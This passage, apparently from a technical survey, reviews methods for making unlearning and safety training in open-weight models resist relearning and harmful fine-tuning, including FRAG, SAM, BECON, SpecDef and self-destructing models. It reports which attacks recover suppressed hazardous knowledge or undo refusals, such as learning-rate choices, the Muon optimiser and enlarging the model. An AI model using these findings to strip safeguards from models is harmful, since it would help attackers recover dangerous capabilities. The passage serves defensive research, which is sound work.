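A damaged network that stays at chance has probably become difficult to train, and lost knowledge may not explain the failure. A ResNet with random weights starts with no information about CIFAR-10, yet it would normally be far above chance after 20 epochs on the same images. The researchers acknowledge that lost capacity may be part of the reason the damaged network fails, at least when the whole top tenth is missing. They didn't report how much the results varied between runs.

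### Where a fact is looked up and where it is read out

A developer can choose which weights to edit using what is known about how a model recalls facts, instead of ranking weights by size or response. Interpretability research suggests that recall has two main stages, lookup and readout. For example, when a model reads an athlete's name, MLP blocks in fairly early layers add information about that person, such as their sport, to the internal representation of the name. Later layers carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn it into an answer. An edit that disrupts either stage would make the answer wrong.

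In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared editing the lookup stage with editing the readout in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Standard tools such as causal tracing select the parts of a model that most affect its final answer, so they tend to favour the readout. To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. They chose the MLP blocks in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, for example).

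They then taught each model a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, training only the selected parts and keeping the number of trainable weights the same for both methods. The relearning attack followed Deeb and Roger's design: they retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The attack recovered up to 63% of the held-back answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage.

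After causal-tracing edits, probes still found the true sport of nearly every edited athlete in the early layers, which suggests that the attack only had to reconnect this information to the output. The true sport was much harder to find there after lookup edits.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget which athletes played basketball, and the same weakness appeared without any retraining. The table shows the share of answers the model was meant to forget but still got right in two question formats, and its MMLU score.

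| Weights trained | Direct question | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation to causal tracing. After either of these edits, the model could still choose the right sport from a list, even when it never named that sport in answer to a direct question.

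The evidence against editing the readout is stronger than the evidence for editing the lookup. In the table, the results of training the whole model are much closer to those of the lookup edit than to those of the readout edits. Guo and colleagues also report that training the whole model, all MLP blocks or randomly chosen parts was competitive with training the lookup blocks in the relearning attack. The test was small, with only 8 or 32 athletes (half of 16 or 64). With only three sports, a random guess would be right a third of the time, so a recovery of 20% suggests that the models often still gave the false sport they had been taught, which is different from having no information about the athlete's sport.

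The same attack on CounterFact, a broader collection of facts, recovered no more than 7% after any of the edits, so those results don't show which edit is more resistant.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the edited weights that would predict resistance, whichever weights the edit had changed. Their image classifiers had recovered forgotten labels after training on retained images alone, but some edits had held up better than others. They proposed two predictors. The first is the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the edited weights $\theta'$, also called the L2 distance:

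$$\|\theta'-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta'_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

The second is *linear mode connectivity*, which concerns the networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights,

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta',\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If the networks along this line perform about as well as the two at its ends, the ends are linearly connected. If performance collapses in between, there is a barrier. A common measure of its height is

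$$B=\max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_0)-\alpha L(\theta')\Big].$$

A loss barrier between the edited and original weights might help a defender because gradient descent moves toward lower loss, so an attacker's training can't easily take the straight path back.

Both a barrier between the edited and original models and the distance the weights moved predicted, to some extent, how well an edit resisted reversal. There was a barrier between the original model and one retrained from scratch. SCRUB, an unlearning method that trains a model to disagree with the original model on the forget set, produced no barrier and moved the weights very little, and it was among the easiest edits to reverse. Methods that shrink the weights while fine-tuning on retained images moved them further and resisted better.

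Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three new methods. *Weight Distortion* adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. *Weight Dist Reg* fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights, so in outline it minimises

$$L_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2 .$$

The third, *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT), is meant to create a loss barrier between the original weights and the current ones. It keeps the retain loss low at the current weights while raising the loss at the midpoint between the two.

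Weight Dist Reg and CBFT resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT produced the higher barrier but moved the weights less, and it was less resistant than Weight Dist Reg, so Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicted resistance more reliably than barrier height did. They also added a second stage of training to models that other methods had already edited. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT made most of these edits considerably harder to reverse, while TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, didn't help in this setting.

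The most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy, and something other than distance may have protected them. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg never use the forgotten images. They push the network away from its trained state and rebuild its performance using the retained images, so they resemble a partial retraining from scratch. This is practical with 49,500 small photographs, but a language model's retained data may be nearly all of its training data.

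Moving the weights further may also protect against recovery when a model is stored at lower numerical precision, which other researchers have found can bring back what a language model had unlearned. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest this happens because unlearning changes the weights of very large models so little that rounding returns many of them to their original values. In their own image classifiers, lowering the precision never brought back the forgotten labels before it ruined the model.

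### Which weights move, as well as how far

Moving the weights far can't be enough to make an edit resist relearning, because random damage also moves them far. Chen and colleagues made this objection to Siddiqui and colleagues in August 2026. They added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B, moving the model a distance of 404. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only slightly, from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning on retained data then lowered it to 53.5%. The noise hadn't removed the knowledge, so fine-tuning had nothing to recover, yet the edit would count as robust if judged by distance or by the lack of any rise in accuracy.

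A model also doesn't have to be far from the original to resist attack. Chen and colleagues' reference model, trained only on TOFU's retained authors, was 3.3 from the original, about a thirtieth as far as the heavily pruned model. Their standard attacks hardly improved its ability to reproduce the forgotten text.

Chen and colleagues argue that an edit lasts if it changes weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoids those that matter for the rest. Their measure of this, the *Forget-Retain Alignment Gap* (FRAG), begins with the inputs to each weight. In a layer with weights $W_{ij}$, let $x_j^f$ be the typical strength of input $j$ on forget texts and $x_j^r$ its strength on retain texts. Each weight gets two importance scores,

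$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that the edit made to the weight, then

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of positive numbers is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if each is large only where the other is small.

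Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1. The input to the first has strength 10 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts, and the input to the second has strength 1 on forget texts and 10 on retain texts. Then $F$ is about $(10, 0.1)$ and $R$ about $(0.1, 10)$. An edit that changes only the first weight has a gap of 0.99. Changing only the second gives −0.99, and changing both equally gives 0. The size of the change doesn't affect the gap, since cosine similarity ignores scale. In the noise experiment, the gap was 0.004, compared with 0.092 for an edit designed to have a high gap. Without the second term, the noise would have scored higher than the designed edit, at 0.38 compared with 0.22.

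### Why silent inputs protect an edit

Such an edit should last because the gradient for any weight is proportional to its input $x_j$. If $x_j=0$ on every retained example, the gradient is also zero, whatever the loss, so training on retained data leaves the weight where the edit put it. For an attacker without forget data, such a weight lies along a perfectly soft direction, meaning that changing it does not change the loss on the attacker's data.

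The argument is less secure when the input is small but not zero. AdamW rescales each weight's update, so a weight with small gradients may still move at a normal pace. Other weights can also take over the missing function, as in the experiments on removed concepts. Even an input that starts at zero may not stay there once training changes the earlier layers.

Training on forget data removes the protection because it activates the inputs that were inactive on retained data, so the edited weights receive gradients again. When Chen and colleagues attacked a pruned three-billion-parameter model by training it on retained data, the forgotten text became only slightly easier to extract. The increase was about three times as large when they added forget data.

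### How well the gap predicts recovery

Computing the gap takes 25 seconds for a one-billion-parameter model, whereas the shortest relearning attack takes about half an hour. To test whether the gap predicts recovery, Chen and colleagues compared 30 edited models, made with five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama. They attacked every model with forget and retain data together and measured recovery by extraction strength, which is high when a model needs to see only a little of a forgotten answer to complete the rest. They then calculated rank correlations between the models' scores and their recovery, where −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less.

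The correlation was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. Because one of the five methods was the paper's own and was designed to have a high gap, the paper repeats the calculation without it. For the remaining 24 models, it reports −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

These figures probably overstate the gap's advantage over distance, though the gap still does better. Recomputing the correlations from the results that Chen and colleagues list for each model gives the reported values for distance, but the correlations for the gap are only about −0.6 across all 30 models and −0.3 across the 24. Rounding in the list can't explain the difference.

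The measure is also of little use for the most common kind of edit, which trains the whole model or entire layers. These edits all have gaps very close to zero, even though some are far easier to reverse than others. The measure mainly separates edits made by deleting selected weights from edits made by training. The barrier between original and edited models was even less useful, because it was zero for all 42 of the paper's language models edited by training or with the paper's own method.

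### Pruning by the same principle

*Forget-Retain Pruning* (FRP) is the method designed to have a high gap. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights by $F_{ij}$, by $R_{ij}$ and by absolute size, and combines the ranks into a score:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|).$$

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of each row in the MLP blocks. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly it avoids weights that matter for retained data, and $\lambda$ makes it favour large weights so that deleting them has a noticeable effect.

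The most direct evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from a comparison with Selective Pruning, an older method that deletes whole neurons that are more active on forget data than on retain data. When the two methods had moved the model almost the same distance (86 for Selective Pruning and 89 for FRP), the same attack raised extraction strength by 0.173 after Selective Pruning and by 0.079 after FRP. The FRP model also had less extractable forgotten text before the attack, but its utility was lower (0.483 versus 0.539).

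FRP's main drawback is lost utility. With the largest forget set, the standard setting reduced the one-billion-parameter model's utility to 0.408, compared with 0.593 for the reference model. Lost utility doesn't fully explain FRP's resistance to relearning, since FRP models recovered only about a fifth to a half as much as RMU models of similar utility. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8% and WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%. Fine-tuning on retained data didn't raise the cybersecurity score, but 42.9% is still far above the 25% expected from guessing. On a smaller Llama model, combining MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU kept cybersecurity accuracy much closer to guessing, even after training on cybersecurity questions, and barely lowered MMLU accuracy.

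Chen and colleagues also ran longer attacks on TOFU, using forget and retain data together. The table shows extraction strength after different numbers of epochs. They made the RMU and NPO models for this test separately from those in the main comparison.

| Model | Utility before attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
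| RMU | 0.581 | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.649 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| FRP | 0.405 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.752 |

The reference model had never trained on the forgotten authors, so its rise to 0.365 is new learning. FRP started at nearly the same level but ended about twice as high, so deleting the chosen weights slowed the recovery without removing everything that helped it. NPO was almost as slow to recover and kept much more of its utility, although it deletes no weights and the NPO models in the main comparison had alignment gaps close to zero. An edit can therefore gain some resistance to relearning in ways that neither the distance the weights move nor the alignment gap captures.

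## Flat regions, steep curvature and slow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss, so developers have also tried to resist relearning by reshaping the loss around the released model. Sharpness-aware unlearning flattens the loss near the edited weights, while immunisation makes it steeper in some directions. The two approaches are compatible because the slope at the released model and the curvature around it are different quantities, and a method published in November 2026 combines them.

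### Forgetting that survives a small change to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a push on the weights and look for an edit that survives the worst push of a given length. Let $\ell_f$ be a loss that is low when the model has forgotten, such as the NPO loss, and $L_r$ the retain loss. They minimise

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta).$$

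The push $\delta$ stands for the attack, and $\rho$ limits its length. Finding the worst push exactly would be expensive, so Fan and colleagues use *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a technique that other researchers developed to help models generalise. SAM treats the loss near $\theta$ as a sloping plane, on which the worst push points straight up the gradient. One update is then

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big[\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)+\lambda\nabla L_r(\theta)\big].$$

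The optimiser takes a trial step of length $\rho$ in the direction that brings the forgotten material back fastest. It computes the forget gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient.

If the loss surface near $\theta$ is treated as a plane, the worst push raises the loss by $\rho$ times the slope, so SAM approximately minimises $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|$. Suppose two edits each have a forget loss of 1, but the slope is 50 at the first and 5 at the second. With $\rho=0.01$, the value Fan and colleagues chose, this objective is 1.5 for the first edit and 1.05 for the second, so SAM favours the second. They describe the effect as lower curvature because reducing the slope by gradient descent involves the Hessian.

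Their main test used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters. They suppressed the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions with NPO, alone or combined with SAM or another smoothing technique, and then fine-tuned the model on a few texts from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. Its second column gives MMLU accuracy before this fine-tuning.

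| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO + random smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
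| NPO + weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

Random smoothing averages the forget loss over random pushes instead of using the worst one, as SAM does. SAM resisted relearning at least as well as every alternative in each attack. It helped most when the attacker reused the same 20 texts, and least when the attacker had 60 different ones. It also helped when the attacker trained on unrelated data, such as news articles or school arithmetic. Setting $\rho$ to 0.001 gave little protection, and setting it to 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

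A radius of $\rho = 0.01$ is tiny compared with the distance an attack moves the weights. The first step of AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, that step moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 0.8, more than eighty times $\rho$. SAM can therefore help against such an attack only if the flat region happens to extend well beyond $\rho$.

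With NPO, SAM also flattens a different loss from the one the attacker uses. NPO scales down the cross-entropy gradient on texts it has already suppressed. If the scaling factor is 0.1, the attacker's cross-entropy loss is ten times as steep on that text as the loss SAM has flattened. Fan and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss along two random directions around their models and found it smoother with SAM. An attacker follows the gradient instead, so the relearning scores are better evidence than the plots.

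### Where sharpness-aware unlearning stops helping

SAM perturbs only the weights that the edit trains. RMU trains three layers of Zephyr, while an attacker can change all of them. Fan and colleagues found that SAM made RMU somewhat more resistant to relearning, though still less so than NPO with SAM, and they attribute the gap to this mismatch. In June 2026, Suslik and colleagues reported that SAM had practically no benefit for edits that train only part of the model. Adding it to RMU or to CRISP, which trains only a small LoRA adapter, changed accuracy after relearning by about one percentage point on both of their models.

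The benefit can also disappear when the edit covers every weight. In the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, the fastest attacks undid NPO with SAM about as quickly as NPO alone. Their attacker had 1,020 questions, while the attackers in the table above had at most 60 texts. SAM seems to help mainly against short attacks with little data.

Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that SAM still separates forget and retain texts mainly along the dominant components of the activations, and relearning easily reverses that separation. Flattening the loss doesn't by itself move the edit away from those components.

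A cruder optimiser may provide some smoothing. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that unlearning with compressed gradients, or with no gradients, can make the edit more robust to later changes in the weights. The gradient-free optimisers unlearned less precisely but gave strong robustness. This may be because they estimate the slope by comparing losses at slightly displaced weights, so they respond to the loss over a small neighbourhood.

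Some researchers deliberately make the loss on the forget set sharper. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers trained to do badly on forgotten images and well on retained ones. SAM usually discourages a network from memorising noise in its training images. They proved that, in a simple two-layer network, SAM still does this for the retained images but overfits the forgotten ones almost as much as ordinary gradient descent does. Their method, Sharp MinMax, therefore splits the model in two, training one part with SAM on the retained images and the other to maximise sharpness on the forgotten images. It gave their best results, especially on strongly memorised images, but those results measure how completely a model forgets particular examples, and an edit can do well at that without being hard to reverse.

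### Steep directions and the condition number

Immunisation prepares a model so that later fine-tuning is slow on a harmful task and remains easy on others. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analysed a case simple enough to solve. The attacker keeps the model's features fixed and trains only a new last layer $w$, using squared error. The features are a linear function of the input, given by a matrix $\theta$. If the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful inputs, the attacker's Hessian is

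$$H_H=\theta^\top K_H\,\theta,\qquad K_H=X_H^\top X_H .$$

It depends on $\theta$, so the developer can set the curvature that the attacker will face.

The highest curvature, $\sigma_{\max}$, limits the attacker to learning rates below $2/\sigma_{\max}$. At a rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, the distance to the attacker's best weights $w^*$ obeys

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\|w_0-w^*\|^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

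where $\kappa$ is the condition number. If $\kappa$ is 100, the right-hand side takes 459 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. If $\kappa$ is 10,000, it takes about 46,000.

Zheng and colleagues train $\theta$ with the ordinary loss on the main task plus two penalties, one that raises the condition number for the harmful task and one that lowers it for the main task. Both Hessians depend on the same $\theta$, so the two penalties can conflict. If the harmful and main data vary along the same directions, in the same order of strength, no $\theta$ can make the harmful task as hard to learn as possible and the main task as easy as possible. This could be a serious obstacle for dual-use subjects, where the harmful and harmless texts probably have much in common.

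On a set of house prices, the method multiplied the condition number for the task chosen as harmful by about 19 and cut it to about a twentieth for the other task. The effects were smaller in image networks, where Zheng and colleagues chose recognising car models as the harmful task and ImageNet classification as the main one. In a ResNet-18, the condition number for the car task rose 2.4-fold, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In a vision transformer, the condition number rose 7.9-fold, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8%. In both cases, a new last layer learned to recognise cars more slowly than it did on networks treated with competing methods.

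The learning curves are needed because a large condition number doesn't prove that training is slow. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the inequality gives only an upper bound on the distance remaining after $t$ steps, and the true distance may be far smaller. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, a single step can undo the stiff edit, although the bound allows hundreds.

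Fine-tuning slows when curvature is much higher in one direction than in the directions the attacker needs. High curvature alone doesn't prove that fine-tuning will be slow. Multiplying every curvature by 1,000 forces the attacker to divide the learning rate by 1,000, but the gradients are also 1,000 times larger, so in exact arithmetic each step makes as much progress as before.

### Combining a plateau with steep curvature

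To guarantee slow training, a developer needs a lower bound on the loss that remains. Nguyen and colleagues derived such bounds for gradient descent. For learning rates below $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$, the bound has the form

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^*\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t+1}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big)-c\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t-i}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the loss on harmful data, $L^*$ is its minimum and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. The right-hand side stays high if the condition number is large and the gradients are small throughout the attack. A region with high loss and small gradients is a *plateau*.

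The two-direction example shows why a defence needs both properties. In each row below, an edit has added 2 to the loss, and the attacker's learning rate is 1 divided by the highest curvature.

| Curvature along the edit | Highest curvature | Condition number | Slope at the start | Steps until 1% of the added loss is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 230 |

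The first edit has a large condition number but lies along the steep direction, so one step undoes it. The second has a gentle slope, but no direction is steep enough to stop the attacker from raising the learning rate to 1. The third lasts because the direction that undoes it is flat and another direction is steep, which forces the attacker to take small steps.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, aims for this combination. It starts with $L_{\text{align}}$, the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers. To measure the slope on harmful data, it takes one trial step of length $\rho$ down the harmful loss $L_H$:

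$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|}.$$

The plateau penalty is how much this step lowers the loss, averaged over a batch of harmful examples, with the largest weights on the examples whose loss changes most. With equal weights, the penalty would be approximately $\rho\|\nabla L_H\|$. This is the same slope penalty as SAM's if the forget loss is the harmful loss with its sign reversed, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

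BECON can't compute the highest and lowest curvatures of a large model directly. It splits the harmful batch into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient $g_k$ as a substitute. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\|g_k\|^2-\lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2 .$$

The last term rewards a large gradient on one group, while the plateau term penalises a large gradient on the whole batch. Training can satisfy both if the groups' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. The substitute is rough because the derivation requires labels sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the actual harmful answers.

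The curvature and plateau terms worked better together than separately in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school arithmetic. A moderation model then flagged 23.9% of responses to malicious requests when the model had received only ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the curvature terms added, 10.4% with the plateau term added, and 3.7% with both. These figures measure whether the model keeps refusing, not whether it has lost any knowledge.

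Attackers who train only on harmful examples can still overcome BECON. The next table gives the share of flagged responses after five passes through such data for BECON and two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise.

| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 28.5% | 42.6% | 56.1% | 55.8% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
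| RepNoise | 10.2% | 13.0% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 56.1% |
| BECON | 1.1% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 54.5% |

At a rate of $10^{-5}$, BECON's share rose from 1.0% after five passes to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. At $10^{-4}$, it reached 47.9% after only five passes. BECON is the strongest of the three against the gentlest attacks, but it has little advantage once the attacker chooses the learning rate well. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

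The choice of optimiser may contribute to this. The theory assumes gradient descent on the full dataset, while the attacks used AdamW. In gradient descent, a slope one tenth as steep makes each step one tenth as long, so each step lowers the loss by about a hundredth as much. AdamW rescales its steps to keep them about the same length, so the same change in slope reduces the progress per step only to about a tenth.

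BECON did better in a test of unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues suppressed biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B with NPO, with and without the plateau and curvature terms. Accuracy on the WMDP questions started at 26% in both models. After three passes of relearning, it was 51% with NPO alone and still 26% with the extra terms. With 60 forget texts, it was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the extra terms. These attacks were short, like the ones that SAM resisted, so we can't tell from them how well the edit would withstand more relearning.

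The protected Llama model remained fairly easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes. It reached 88.5% on a news classification task, compared with 84.1% for the unprotected model, but 16.0% on school arithmetic, compared with 18.2%. Before fine-tuning, its MMLU score was about half a point lower than the unprotected model's. The drop was larger on ARC, a set of science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%.

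### SpecDef: steeper curvature with the same outputs

Rosati and colleagues raise the curvature without training the model. A weight matrix stretches its input more along some directions than others, and its *singular values* are the stretch factors. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in each of a few layers by a factor $\alpha$, then adds a layer that shrinks the result by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay the same. They prove that the highest curvature of the loss is at least as large as a quantity that grows with these singular values, provided the neighbouring layers are suitably aligned.

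A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $abx$ shows the effect. It fits its one training example, for which $x=1$. With half the squared error as the loss, the highest curvature is $a^2+b^2$. If $a=b=1$, the curvature is 2. If $a=1000$ and $b=0.001$, the output is still $x$, but the curvature is about a million, and gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below about $2\times10^{-6}$. If a larger network needed the same low rate in every direction, a direction with a curvature of 1 would take over two million steps to train.

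Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models hardly learn at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$, so in practice they choose $\alpha$ large enough to make training unstable at every rate above that threshold. They found the threshold by experiment, so it may not hold for training set-ups they didn't try.

Relearning failed on a Llama-3.1-8B model protected by SpecDef with $\alpha=10{,}000$ at all five learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. Perplexity doubled by the first or second check, and accuracy on the biology questions ended between 17% and 20%. Without SpecDef, the same model had reached 60% at every rate. Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a successful defence, which is reasonable because the attacker gets nothing useful.

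A smaller multiplier gave less reliable protection. With $\alpha=1{,}000$ and the lowest learning rate, at least one run collapsed, but average accuracy rose to 42%. When the attacker used the Muon optimiser at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this multiplier made relearning easier. Average accuracy reached 53%, compared with 29% without SpecDef, and no run collapsed. Raising the curvature also makes some gradients larger, which can speed up training as long as it remains stable. Only $\alpha=100{,}000$ made Muon runs collapse reliably at every learning rate tried.

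The required strength also depended on the task. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, some runs avoided collapse at four of the five learning rates with $\alpha=10{,}000$, but none did with $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, $\alpha=10{,}000$ was enough to break every LoRA run at the three learning rates they tested.

SpecDef hardly affects the model's performance before fine-tuning. With multipliers from 1,000 to one billion, scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. But the added layers take up memory. Protecting all layers of SmolLM2, a small model, increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

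The larger drawback is that SpecDef obstructs harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning, because it raises the curvature for all training data. Someone can still download and run the protected model, but can't easily train it for medical notes or a new language. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might slow training only on selected data. Such a version would have to overcome the obstacle Zheng and colleagues identified, which arises when harmful and harmless data vary along the same directions.

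### The limit on slowing an opponent

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an opponent with enough knowledge can restore fast training with overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. They first show that any method that raises the highest curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs unchanged, must do so by changing the weight matrices. This result assumes that the inputs have a bounded size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify signals or curvature. They then show that an opponent can counter any such change by making the model larger.

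Restoring fast training to the fully protected SmolLM2 required making the model about 4 times as large when the defender's multiplier was 100,000, 6 times as large at one million and 10 times as large at ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A hundredfold increase in the multiplier therefore raised the required size by a factor of only 2.5. These requirements might deter someone with one small graphics card, but not a well-funded group.

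The theorem covers SpecDef and any other method that slows training by inflating singular values while preserving what the model does. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to all defences that work by slowing training, but this depends partly on less formal arguments. For instance, they dismiss moving the weights far from where the attacker needs them as a defence, because pretrained models already start close to good solutions for most tasks. However, in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, the edits that moved the weights furthest resisted relearning best, which is some evidence against that argument.

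BECON's plateau term isn't strictly covered either. It reduces a slope instead of raising the highest curvature, and the training that produces the plateau changes the model's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues still suggest that their results under the strongest attacks reflect a limit that current open-weight defences share. Their tests are consistent with that, but similar scores for three defences can't establish a general limit.

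Slowing training can still be worthwhile when nobody is trying to defeat the protection. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident, and a user who sees training collapse will probably stop. Rosati and colleagues recommend convergence control for such cases, not as security against a determined opponent.

The theorem also does not rule out defences that remove the capability the attacker wants to recover. If a model never learned the capability, an attacker who restores fast training must still find suitable data and pay for all the training needed to teach it.

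## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Before releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune a temporary copy as an attacker would, measure how well the copy does the suppressed task, and change the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. After many repetitions, the original should be a poor starting point for relearning. This addresses the nested problem of resistance directly, but it trains against an average over the attacks the developer can simulate rather than the best attack within a given budget.

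### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this approach for models whose weights become public. They wanted to make fine-tuning for a harmful task so costly that an attacker might as well start from random weights. For an attacker with $n$ examples $D_n$, they define the released model's head start as

$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}},D_n)\big),$$

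where $f$ ranges over fine-tuning procedures and $M$ is the score on the harmful task. The aim is a head start of zero or less. This is a stricter standard than matching an oracle, because a random network also lacks the general knowledge that an oracle would have.

The algorithm *meta-learned adversarial censoring* (MLAC) has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps. The outer loop changes the original weights to raise the copy's loss on that task during those steps, while also training the model on a task it should still be able to do. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly, but MLAC aims for weights from which the network learns the harmful task slowly.

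Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies with the gendered pronouns replaced. The model had to keep its ability to identify a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The attacker tried 50 fine-tuning set-ups and kept the best. However many examples they had, the attacker did about as well with the MLAC-trained model as with a randomly initialised network. A version with no inner steps, meaning no simulated fine-tuning, gave no visible protection. Sixteen inner steps were nearly enough, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000.

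The method needed a correction because gender had only two labels in these data. Maximising the loss can teach a model to give the wrong label every time, and an attacker could then swap the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker readjust its outputs before they computed the loss. They didn't test larger models, or whether the protected model could still learn harmless tasks outside its training.

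### How TAR works

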